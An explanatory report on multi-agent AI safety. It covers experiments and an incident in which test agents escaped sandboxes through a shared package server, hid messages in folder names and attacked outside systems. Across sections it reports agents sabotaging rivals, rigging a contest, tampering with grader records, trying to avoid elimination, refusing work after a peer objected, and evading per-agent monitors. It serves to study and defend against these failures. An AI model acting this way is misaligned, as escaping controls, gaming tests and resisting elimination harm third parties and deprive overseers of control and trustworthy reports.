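The group also generated about four times as much text, 27 million tokens (short chunks of text) against 6.5 million. Roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the core code, where nobody had told the separate agents to look. Within the core code, the group found about five flaws per million tokens and the separate agents about three, which Anthropic considers comparable. Most of the difference between 266 flaws and 21 therefore comes from the group doing more work and looking in more places.

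Cooperation may still explain some of the difference. The agents in the group built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. But the group was also free to search wherever it liked. A fairer test would give separate agents the same freedom and the same number of tokens.

### Groups that depend on one another's work

Building software together is harder than searching for flaws, where an agent that missed one did not spoil anyone else's work. Anthropic told swarms of 10 to 80 agents to create a fantasy game in 12 hours, and all the games were bad. With 80 agents, Opus 4.6 opened 980 pull requests (proposals to change the shared code) but completed few of them, largely because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of theirs accepted, mainly by having each agent keep to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 got its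 changes accepted while its agents worked on the same files.

Groups can also fail to use what their members know. In another of Anthropic's experiments, four agents discussed two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. The facts all four agents shared favoured the worse option, while each of the decisive facts favouring the better one was known to only one agent. Across 400 runs per model, groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups on the other models chose correctly between 17% and 36% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

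Human groups make this mistake too. People tend to discuss what they all already know, and someone with a new fact may not mention it or may give in once the others agree. More trust between agents would not fully solve the problem, because agents also need to recognise false reports. When one of four sources in a routing task often lied, Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

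### One agent for each person

Agents in a company or a city will often work for different people who want the same limited resource. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each user had their own agent against a single coordinator that served all the users. The 77 scenarios covered four settings: a shared computing budget, a queue for merging code, a fully booked clinic, and group orders or bookings.

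The coordinator generally did better. With Opus 5, it achieved 64% of the best possible result on the computing budget, compared with 30% for a team whose members could exchange messages and 7% for a team whose members could not. The gap was smaller in the merge queue, at 92% to 81%.

In the group orders, one user had a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the team. Someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but it was in that agent's context in only 47–67% of cases, because agents placed orders before reading their messages. The researchers then reran failed orders with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read all its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these reruns honoured the request, compared with 46% of reruns without the rule.

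Letting agents message each other made them less successful in the clinic. Each agent acting for an urgent patient had to get that patient an appointment in time and rebook anyone it displaced. Opus 5 agents that could share only the clinic's notes and calendar succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 70% in the same scenarios for those that could also message each other. Many agents gave their patient a later appointment when they should have displaced a routine visit. Clear instructions to book urgent patients that day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call raised the team's success across all the scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%. Without those instructions, the coordinator had succeeded 84.3% of the time.

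A good group result can also hide bad behaviour. In the computing budget experiment, agents on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a developer that measured only how much valuable work got done could favour agents that interfere with other users' jobs.

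### Safety as someone else's job

Comparing groups with single agents matters more for accountability when a group will do something that a single agent would not. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, built simulated consultancies and software teams and gave them 12 tasks. Ten were client requests modelled on cases in which US regulators had taken action against companies. In one, a client asked how to increase a regional bank's profits. It was modelled on the case of Countrywide Financial, a lender that had increased its profits through discriminatory loans.

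With Opus 4.1, the organisations produced proposals that were better for business but less ethical, as judged against Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale. They were also more likely to refuse a request, which earned a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from organisations also rated the single agents' proposals as more ethical, giving them 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for the organisations' proposals.

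The records suggest two reasons. Agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections, did not consider the ethics of the whole plan. When an agent did object, others ignored it and left that agent out of later emails, so the objection never reached the final proposal.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examined the cause more closely with two of the same software tasks. In one, agents wrote a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The instructions asked the agents to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating the 27 needed to reach 95% would bring the average cost to at least $1,445 a patient, so the agents had to choose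 which goal to sacrifice.

In the other task, they wrote a program to recommend news articles from a set in which the most popular were mostly misinformation. The researchers ran each task about 30 times for each model and arrangement. The table shows how many percentage points lower a team of one manager and eight programmers scored than a single agent, measured by the share of sepsis cases caught or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

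| Model | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer who had tested a Mythos Preview team only on the news task would have had little reason to expect its results on the sepsis task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility. Psychologists introduced the term in the 1960s to explain why people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. Each programmer in the team wrote one part of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data and notice that it missed patients, and less likely to fix the problem if they noticed. When the researchers accounted statistically for these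 differences, 84% of the average gap disappeared.

By the same calculation, these behaviours explained only 16% of the gap on the news task, and that might be chance. The researchers could not assign the behaviours at random, so they cannot be sure that these caused the gap. Diffusion of responsibility is a good explanation for the sepsis teams' results, but something else must account for most of the gap in the news teams.

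The researchers did assign the remedies at random, which makes the evidence about them stronger. A safety lead was a programmer who was responsible for the whole program and could change any part of it. A safety document stated what the finished program had to do to be safe. The next table shows the average improvement over the ordinary team across all five models, in percentage points.

| Change | Sepsis task | News task |
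|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 | 4 |
| Safety document | 15 | 5 |
| Safety lead | 26 | 2 |
| Safety document and safety lead | 32 | 9 |
| One agent instead of a team | 24 | 12 |

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Shen and colleagues had seen reviewers run the existing tests and approve work that conflicted with their own. Such reviews can give the false impression that somebody has checked the whole program.

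A safety lead resembles the overseer whom Thompson wants organisations to appoint in advance, but a lead does not solve every group's problems. Naming one agent chief executive made little difference in Anthropic's games. Letting only a lead place group orders worked about as well as simply trying again, because the lead could still order before reading its messages. But when Paliskara and colleagues gave teams sharing a computing budget a lead told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator. Leads seem to help most when nobody is otherwise looking after the group as a whole.

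### Agents with conflicting instructions

All the agents in those software teams shared a goal. In another experiment, Anthropic gave three agents access to the same Python program and told each to convert it to a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and there were 120 runs per model.

Agents on every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and fought back. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down competing processes, and disguised their own code as a rival's. Each agent saw only its own instruction and the damage the others were doing, whereas a single agent with all three instructions could have seen that they conflicted.

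Models differed greatly in how the fights ended. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the fight ended when one agent locked out the others, or did not end at all. 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked the others out and then let them back in. In many of the peaceful endings, agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to step in, which none of OpenAI's agents had done in July.

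Agents that reached a truce could still fail to do what their users wanted. In several Mythos 5 runs, the three agents held a contest to see which of their programming languages performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. When it won, the other two accepted defeat and abandoned their users' instructions without asking anyone.

Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. Any developer could expect trouble from three agents with incompatible orders and full control of one machine, but there is no way to predict from the instructions whether it will be sabotage, surrender or a rigged contest.

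### How bad behaviour spreads

Agents can come into conflict without one persuading another, but in July agents joined an attack that others had started. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats such behaviour like an epidemic, separating how it starts from how it spreads. It hypothesises that agents rarely think of a harmful shortcut themselves but readily continue one that reaches them as another agent's plan. If so, tests of single agents would measure how often agents invent harmful shortcuts, which is rare, and miss the more common problem of agents continuing them.

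In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead an agent to pass them on. They had a language model rewrite messages carrying such ideas over many generations and kept the versions that spread best. Then they put one into the instructions of one agent in a team of six assigned to write code.

Harmless ideas, such as a love of whales, generally spread better than harmful ones. The belief that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running on GPT-5.4, Haiku 4.5 or Sonnet 4.6. Some of the Gemini agents stopped work and planned how to "purge" agents that had not adopted the belief, though seriously harmful actions were rare.

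The researchers also studied longer chains, in which two agents met, talked, and then lost everything except their files. If an infected agent has a probability *p* of infecting each new agent it meets, the message tends to spread exponentially once each carrier meets more than 1/*p* others. Some messages told agents to perform an action, such as running an unknown installation script. Carriers that had copied such a message into their standing instructions infected a new agent about 55% of the time, so two meetings each would be enough to keep it spreading. Carriers that had stored it in another file did so 17% of the time and would need six meetings each.

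A short warning about self-spreading ideas stopped transmission completely, even after the researchers bred new messages to defeat it. Warned agents sometimes persuaded an infected agent to clean up its own instructions. On a simulated social network, where agents were more suspicious and saw many unrelated posts, the messages spread only if they included an actual computer virus. Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts but no very successful outbreak on Moltbook, and they call the risk "real but currently limited".

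Anderson suspects that these messages were easy to stop partly because it is hard to simulate ideas that would arise and spread in a real swarm. The events of July support his view. OpenAI's agents mostly passed on tips that seemed useful for the task they already had, so a warning about strange ideologies might not make an agent suspicious of a working password.

### Two weeks with real email and chat

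In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave up some experimental control to get closer to real use. They set up six agents with memories, email accounts, an account on the chat service Discord and almost unrestricted control of their own computers. Over two weeks, 20 researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to adopt a "constitution", kept in an online document that the researcher could still edit. The researcher then added "holidays" with special rules. On one of them, Ash emailed another agent to try to get it to shut down. Although the document had not been selected over generations for its ability to spread, Ash also shared it with a third agent without being told to, which exposed that agent to the researcher's later edits.

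Agents can also make each other more cautious. An agent called Doug refused a researcher's request to move a file, while another, Mira, agreed to the same request. When they discussed it in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira, without any human suggesting it, that the requests looked like an attempt to manipulate them. Mira then decided to stop complying.

Agreement between agents does not always mean they are right. The agents Doug and Mira each received an email from someone who claimed to be their owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both correctly rejected the claim and congratulated each other. However, they had checked it by asking the Discord account, which an impostor would have controlled if the claim were true.

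In another trial, a researcher told two agents to reply to each other's messages, and they were still doing so nine days later. They had wasted only about 60,000 tokens. During an earlier loop, the agents' owner became so alarmed that he or she shut one of them down, and only later discovered that a person had been prompting the agents to continue every few messages.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that certain failures can happen, not to measure how often they do. Humans started most of the agents' actions, and the study did not test a comparable single agent. It is therefore good evidence that bad rules can spread between agents with real tools, but it does not show how much more dangerous the agents were together than one would be alone.

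### From small groups to large ones

A developer could have expected the kind of failure in most of these cases. Social scientists had already described people who overlook unshared facts, leave emergencies to others or crowd onto the same road, and copies of one model are even more likely to act alike than people are. The size of a failure is much harder to predict, and experience with one model may not carry over to the next. When Shen and colleagues replaced Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly vanished for consulting and sepsis but remained just as large for news. Srinivasan and colleagues found a 35-point gap on sepsis with Opus 4.6, though they organised their teams somewhat differently. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with GPT models.

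Results can also change with the size of a group. As teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5. On OpenAI's message board, hundreds of agents joined the attack within hours, whereas extrapolating from these teams to 1,200 agents might have suggested that nearly all would do nothing. None of the experiments recreated the conditions on the message board.

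Most of the experiments also ended within hours or after a set number of steps. Reid and colleagues point out that failures between agents often need time to appear, spread and grow. *Emergence World* (2026) runs a simulation continuously because short tests are not designed to reveal slow changes in behaviour, new coalitions or bad habits that pass between agents. But long runs with many agents are expensive. Running 74 of Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios once with Opus 5 teams takes about 3.4 billion tokens.

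Small experiments may exaggerate some dangers. Anthropic expects deployed agents to act less alike than the identical copies it tested, because they will have different histories and run on different companies' models. Real groups will also include people. When Ezaki and colleagues put 15 agents and 5 humans on the same roads, the average journey was shorter than with agents alone. But the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the humans' 44, so people who sent an agent would have fared much worse than those who chose for themselves.

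## What testing before deployment can show

Experimenters have produced several kinds of group failure in the laboratory, so a developer could test for them before launch. OpenAI's tests since July suggest that it could have caught part of the problem this way. But finding no failures in a group shows much less than finding none in the same number of separate agents, and developers publish few tests of groups.

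### What system cards report

A system card describes a developer's tests of a new model. In most of these tests, testers give one copy of the model a question or a task and count how often it does something wrong. The results can lead to repairs. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of an OpenAI model that, with its outer filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied another variant before releasing the model in November. That variant refused every such request.

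Groups of agents get far less attention. Anderson wrote on 26 August 2026 that the system card for Anthropic's Opus 5 included some basic tests of what groups can do, and that the only other group test in system cards was Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run rival businesses. Anthropic lists "multi-agent orchestration" among Opus 5's capabilities, alongside search and handling long texts. Such tests mainly measure how well a group performs, although the vending test also showed Claude forming illegal cartels.

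Eight days after Anderson's post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) added tests of contact between agents. In one, an agent had a browsing task and no internet connection, but it could reach a simulated message board. The researchers had filled the board with improper instructions, such as telling the agent to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July attack, engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them.

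The other "agents" on this board were text that the researchers had written beforehand, so the test measures how one agent reacts to messages, not what a group would do. OpenAI adds that it had noticed internally that agents working for the same user in the same software communicate with one another, but that none of its measurements covers this behaviour.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. It includes a test called "Don't Help Peer", according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The name suggests that this test also examines how one agent responds to another.

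### One group is one trial

If a developer tests 1,200 agents in sealed-off environments and none fails, the true failure rate may still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the highest failure rate at which all the agents would still pass at least 5% of the time. If each agent fails with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* agents pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is about 0.25% for 1,200 agents.

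The calculation assumes independence, meaning that one agent's failure does not change the chance that another will fail. Agents that share a channel break this assumption. If all 1,200 can influence one another, the developer has watched one group once, so *n* is 1 and the bound is 95%. Thirty clean runs of the whole group, with 36,000 agents in total, lower the bound only to about 9.5%. A bound of 0.25% per group would take about 1,200 runs and 1.44 million agents.

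| How the agents run | Independent trials | Upper bound after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 separate agents | 1,200 | 0.25% per agent |
| 60 groups of 20 | 60 | 4.9% per group |
| 12 groups of 100 | 12 | 22% per group |
| 1 group of 1,200 | 1 | 95% per group |
| 30 groups of 1,200 | 30 | 9.5% per group |

The bound is as high as 95% because one clean run rules out very little, not because the group will probably fail. Splitting the agents into smaller groups gives the developer more trials, but those trials don't test the large group it intends to run.

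The separate test doesn't rule out failures either. If each agent fails 0.25% of the time, the chance that at least one of the next 1,200 will fail is also 95%. But the damage would be limited, since about three agents would fail on average and the rest would carry on as before. In a connected group, one agent's failure can spread to hundreds of others, as it did in July.

Test runs count as independent trials only if nothing passes between them. Some agents in AISI's 122 runs found accounts and instructions that agents in other runs had left on GitHub, even though the runs looked separate. A developer that reuses a server or a set of accounts across runs may have far fewer independent trials than it thinks.

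Testing is much better at finding common failures than at ruling out rare ones. If a group of agents fails half the time, three test runs have an 87.5% chance of showing the failure at least once. Improvised messaging on OpenAI's server was probably a common failure, because agents set up a message board in May and built another within days of losing it. A realistic group test might well have exposed it. OpenAI had in effect run such a test by late June, when its staff saw the messages and let the run continue.

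The incidents Anthropic found in its own records were much rarer. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, Claude models reached the live systems of real organisations three times in 141,006 cybersecurity runs. At that rate, a developer that tested 1,200 agents would have about a 2.5% chance of seeing at least one such incident.

### Small groups, short runs and strangers

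Suppose one agent in 500 would start a message board if it got stuck. A group of 20 has a 4% chance of containing such an agent, and a group of 1,200 has a 91% chance. Testing 60 separate groups of 20 would be just as likely to include one, but only 19 other agents could read its posts, so the tester might see an odd note and no attack.

A test can also be too short to reveal a failure. According to OpenAI's timeline, the first message on the rebuilt server came about 19 hours after the first agents in the investigators' data started, and agents first took confidential data from a Hugging Face server after about 80 hours. A 12-hour test, the length of Anthropic's game-building experiment, would have ended before the first message, and a three-day test would have ended before the theft.

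The research model may also have acquired the habit during training. OpenAI had trained it while the first message board was open, so a group test of an earlier version might have turned out differently.

A developer can run as many copies of its own agents as it needs in a test, but not of other organisations' agents. Reid and colleagues expect organisations' agents to deal increasingly with both known and unknown counterparties. A travel company might test its booking agent against the agents of three hotel chains, then encounter a fourth chain's agent, or the same three after they have changed models. If ten suppliers each replace their model four times a year, each of the 40 replacements changes that supplier's pairings with the other nine, leaving 360 changed pairings to test annually.

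The company could instead test its agent against a stand-in designed to misbehave, as OpenAI did with its planted messages. This shows how the agent handles the kinds of misbehavior the tester thought of, but not what two agents would come up with together when neither is following a script.

### Models that suspect a test

To predict how Astra would behave inside the company, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past sessions and had the model redo the last step of each in a simulation. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness that it might be under evaluation in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such remarks in 41% of Astra's samples at a very high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were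 not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI found still more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI tried to correct for this problem by excluding every task in which either model said it suspected a test. On the remaining tasks, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. Excluding those tasks helps, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down. OpenAI also found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to include anything incriminating.

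Test results can mislead when a model suspects it is being tested. It may behave well because it expects someone to be watching, or recklessly because it believes nobody real will suffer, as Mythos 5 often did in AISI's simulations. OpenAI's agents in July knew they were taking a test, and some tried to tamper with their own records to fool the automated grader. In a connected group, an agent that spotted a flaw in the test setup could tell the others, so one mistake by the testers might spoil the whole run.

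### Tests that cause harm

The attack on Hugging Face and the incidents at AISI and Anthropic all began in tests of hacking ability. Such tests run without filters and give models powerful tools, hard targets and plenty of time. An escape does the most damage under these same conditions. After the disclosures, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty.

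Testers can avoid the danger by simulating everything outside the model. AISI did this when it examined Astra, using other language models to invent the result of each command so that the agent could not affect a real system. But Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, and it sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. AISI could not tell how much this affected Astra's actions.

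OpenAI's simulation of coding sessions was fairly convincing. When a judge model was asked to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. A server that 1,200 agents use at once would be much harder to simulate, because anything one agent wrote there would have to be there when the others looked. For testing groups of agents, running the real software on machines with no physical connection to the internet is probably more practical.

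### OpenAI's tests after the attack

Codex, OpenAI's coding product, had a similar effect in the evaluation where ChatGPT's usual setup made break-ins far rarer. In experiments that OpenAI calls preliminary, running the model with Codex's software and instructions could reduce attacks on infrastructure outside the task to less than 1% of their level under the lighter instructions that OpenAI uses to evaluate research models.

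This figure is a share of the baseline rate, not the share of all agents that attack. If half of all agents attacked at baseline, 1% of that would be 0.5%, or six agents in a group of 1,200. Six could be enough if they were able to share what they found. But the result suggests that customers' agents are much less likely to start an attack like the one in July, and that the instructions and software around a model can make a large difference. The July test did not have these protections because OpenAI had left out the production setup.

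For a second test, OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted another copy of the flag in a part of the test system that the agent had no legitimate reason to attack. At the highest reasoning setting and without production safeguards, Sol made a substantial attack on this decoy in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the tasks legitimately. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Sol's rate as 48%.

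Sol's result is more relevant to July than Astra's. Each agent in this test worked alone, and more than half of Sol's runs still ended in an attack on infrastructure, so OpenAI could have discovered this tendency without running a swarm. It already had the benchmark, and its own evaluations could show which tasks no model had solved. The package server was a reasonable place to plant a decoy because it was one of the few things the agents could reach, although this is easier to see after the attack. If agents had attacked the decoy, OpenAI might have decided not to let them share a server, but the test would not have shown that hundreds of agents would organise themselves.

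Astra made no attacks in the decoy test, but this result is harder to interpret. OpenAI did not train the model on similar decoys, although it did penalise cheating in other tasks, so Astra seems to have applied a general lesson to a new case. However, in another test modelled on a recent incident, AISI gave Astra hard simulated hacking tasks in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions, such as attacks on outside software projects, in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500.

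OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that the company used the decoy test again in October, for GPT-6.1 Terra. Reusing a fixed test makes it easy to compare models, but the test may become less informative over time. Anderson expects accounts of the Hugging Face attack to end up in later models' training data. A future model may avoid the decoy because it recognises the situation, and still be willing to attack a less famous target.

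### Impossible tasks on purpose

A developer can test how its agents behave when stuck by giving them tasks it knows they cannot complete. For single agents, there is good evidence that this reveals problems. *ImpossibleBench* exposed cheating in 2025, and OpenAI's decoy test did the same after the attack. Training records can also reveal such problems. On 8 May, four days before the first message on the package server, an agent received a spreadsheet task with links it could not open and tried to break through the server to reach them.

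In a group test, the developer would mix impossible tasks with ordinary ones and count how many agents report that they are stuck, how many attack something, and how many start looking for other agents. OpenAI has done part of this with separate agents. It read a sample of Sol's reasoning from the decoy test and found speculation about other agents and the possibility of contacting them in 43% of the runs. The figure for Astra was under 4%, and Astra arguably tried to make contact in 0.2% of runs. For connected groups, the closest evidence comes from July, when the agents on the board mostly discussed tasks that no model had ever solved.

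### Searches for channels that nobody designed

A tester can search for hidden channels by writing a random marker to every service that one sandbox can reach, then looking for it from another sandbox. This takes little effort and does not require a running model. It would probably have found the channel on OpenAI's first server, where all agents had the same login and could store files for others to read. The first known file that an agent wrote there dates from 20 April, more than two months before the alert in June.

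Testers would have had to search the second server more carefully. When OpenAI rebuilt it, it restricted the kinds of requests that agents could make, so the agents wrote their messages in folder names. Testers therefore need to check names, logs and error messages as well as file contents. They will still miss channels that open only after an agent exploits an unknown flaw.

OpenAI says it is adding decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, along with programs that regularly check whether its barriers hold. It is also developing tools that use its own models to look for weaknesses. It has not reported any results, so there is no direct evidence yet of how many channels such searches find.

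### Runs of increasing size

Before running 1,200 agents, a developer could run the same tasks with one agent, then 10, 40 and 160, and stop to investigate whenever something new appears. No direct evidence shows that this would have predicted July's attack. Existing results give some reason for doubt, since teams that shared a computing budget became less active as they grew, while hundreds of agents on the message board joined in.

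Measuring how readily one agent acts on another's message may be more useful. Sol followed the planted instructions in 52% of runs. Papadopoulos and colleagues gave a threshold of 1/*p* for spreading ideas. By that threshold, if every agent that followed an instruction also passed it on, the instruction would spread once each carrier reached two others. Small groups might stay below that number, but a message board with hundreds of readers would exceed it.

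The estimate is rough because an agent can obey a message without repeating it. OpenAI also revised the test several times to provoke the behaviour, so 52% is probably higher than the rate in ordinary use. But with a measurement like this, a developer could at least predict the result for the next size up and check it.

### Staged release and stopping rules

In a staged release, a developer gives a system more users or more access to the world only after it has behaved well at the previous stage. OpenAI released Astra this way. The model had to pass alignment tests before anyone inside the company could use it. After a period of restricted use, OpenAI made it more widely available to employees as a coding agent. At the public launch, a limited set of organisations received it first, and OpenAI's other paying customers were due to get it over the following days.

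The early stages also supply trials that a laboratory could not. If 100 organisations each run one group and none has a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate for such groups falls to about 3%, provided that the groups are independent and someone would have noticed a failure. A few days may be too short to notice one, because OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to discover that its own agents were responsible. No published comparison shows how many incidents staged releases prevent.

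A stopping rule sets out in advance which events will end a stage. Without one, staff have to decide under pressure whether an odd event justifies interrupting expensive work. OpenAI is now drawing up a list of events that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs. Its monitors page staff at any hour for the most severe alerts. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. The run in late June would have stopped under such a rule, because staff had investigated the alert and confirmed it was real.

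## Whether a safety case can cover a group of agents

Test results, barriers and stopping rules protect people only if they work together. Engineers in other industries check this with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### How a safety case works

A safety case starts from a top claim, such as "this lift will not injure its passengers". The engineer breaks it into sub-claims, for example that the cable will hold the car and that the brake will stop it if the cable snaps. Each sub-claim needs evidence, such as a test in which the brake stopped a falling car. Each sub-claim also rests on assumptions, for example that no more than eight people will get in.

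A defeater is a fact that would undermine a step in the argument. A crack in the cable is a defeater because it shows that a sub-claim is false. Other defeaters only remove the reason for believing a sub-claim. If the testers dropped an empty car, the brake may still work with eight people inside, but the test is no longer good evidence that it will.

Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that operators show the regulator why each installation was safe, instead of just following detailed rules. Two neighbouring platforms had added to the danger by continuing to pump into the connected pipelines after the first explosion.

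A safety case can also make people wrongly confident that a system is safe. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that people had treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise because they assumed an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. The contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open.

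*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, adapts the method to advanced AI. The last step is to ask how parts that each seem acceptable could cause harm together. That step can apply to groups of agents, but finding evidence for it is harder.

### The argument behind OpenAI's test

OpenAI has not published a safety case for the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, so the argument below is a reconstruction based on the controls described in its technical report. The top claim would have been that agents without filters could practise hacking in the test environment without harming anyone outside it.

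| Sub-claim | Assumption behind it | What defeated it |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent is isolated, so it can do only what one agent can do | Agents have nowhere to leave things for one another | All the agents could write to the package server |
| The network is restricted, so agents cannot reach outside systems | The package server will fetch only software | Agents exploited the server and used it to reach the internet |
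| Staff will act on alerts, so any escape will be short | Whoever sees an alert will understand it and stop the test | On-call staff saw the message board in June and let the test continue |

The package server weakened all three sub-claims. It let the agents communicate with each other and get out of their sandboxes. It probably also made them harder to notice, because agents had a legitimate reason to contact it constantly. From 9 July, agents replaced a trusted program image in the server's storage with one they controlled. If another sandbox had loaded that image, their code would have run there, though OpenAI found no evidence that this happened.

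Safety barriers that depend on the same server can fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If two barriers each fail in 2% of tests, and they fail independently, both will fail in one test in 2,500. If they share a server, both could fail in one test in 50.

OpenAI says it designed its network controls to address three risks: uncontrolled outbound traffic, connections to prohibited destinations, and too little visibility into what a model did on the network. Communication between agents is not on that list. A reviewer who checked the controls against those three risks could have approved every one without asking whether an agent in one sandbox could leave a message for an agent in another.

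Writing the argument down would not have contained the agents, but it might have helped in late May, when staff first noticed the message board and the unauthorised internet access. These contradicted two of the three sub-claims, so anyone reading the list would have had to explain why hacking tests could still go ahead on the same infrastructure.

Anthropic has made similar assumptions that turned out to be false. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude got into real organisations' systems during tests built by an outside partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic missed one of the incidents, from January, in its first search of its records because it overlooked some transcripts with internet access. It then searched about 481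 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Isolation between agents has failed in practice. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026) that Anthropic accidentally put several Mythos 5 agents that were solving maths problems into one environment, with shared files, tools and usage limits. The agents tried to eliminate one another and to avoid being eliminated. A safety case therefore needs evidence that agents are actually separated, because a design document shows only that the developer intended it.

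### Arguments about one agent, applied to many

Developers mostly argue that a model is not capable enough to do serious harm, that it has no harmful goals, or that controls would contain it if it tried to do harm.

Evidence that a model is not capable enough to cause serious harm usually comes from testing one agent, and it does not carry over to a group whose members can share discoveries. When Anthropic had agents look for software flaws, agents working as a group and agents working separately found flaws in the core code at broadly similar rates for the same amount of text. If this held generally, a developer could estimate, at least in part, what a group can do by giving separate agents the same total budget.

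In July, some agents sacrificed their own tasks to gather information for the group, which is a reason to doubt that a safety case can cover a group of agents. Anderson also notes that models rarely connect findings from different fields unless someone prompts them. If one agent asks another to look for a particular weakness, the two may be able to combine flaws that neither would have combined alone.

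The argument from goals has been important to developers. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) relied largely on the view that the company's model had no coherent dangerous goals and could not carry out complex sabotage unnoticed. Anderson thinks a safety case of this kind would fail, because agents can be dangerous without a lasting hostile aim. OpenAI's agents, for example, were only trying to pass a test, and hundreds of them acted alike.

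Attitudes can spread in the same way. IT之家 describes another episode from Anthropic's August risk report, in which agents with a shared notepad were looking for training data that would make a model misaligned without alarming human reviewers. One agent wrote there that it was uncomfortable with evading safety monitoring, and the others then refused to continue. Many people would sympathise with the refusal, but Anthropic called this concerning because the same pattern could cause more serious problems if it became widespread. Evidence about an agent's goals therefore has to cover attitudes it might pick up from other agents.

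Containment is the most promising safety argument for a group of agents, since barriers can work regardless of what the agents are trying to do. But developers often set limits for each agent separately. If each agent is limited to 100 requests a minute, 1,200 agents can together send 120,000 requests a minute without any of them exceeding the limit.

Monitoring has the same weakness if the monitor reads one agent's record at a time. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that such monitoring fails when someone splits a harmful job among several agents. If the monitor runs on the same model as the agents, whatever misleads them may mislead the monitor too. Anderson recommends using a different model for the monitor, ideally from a different family.

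### Anthropic's risk report and misalignment in some contexts

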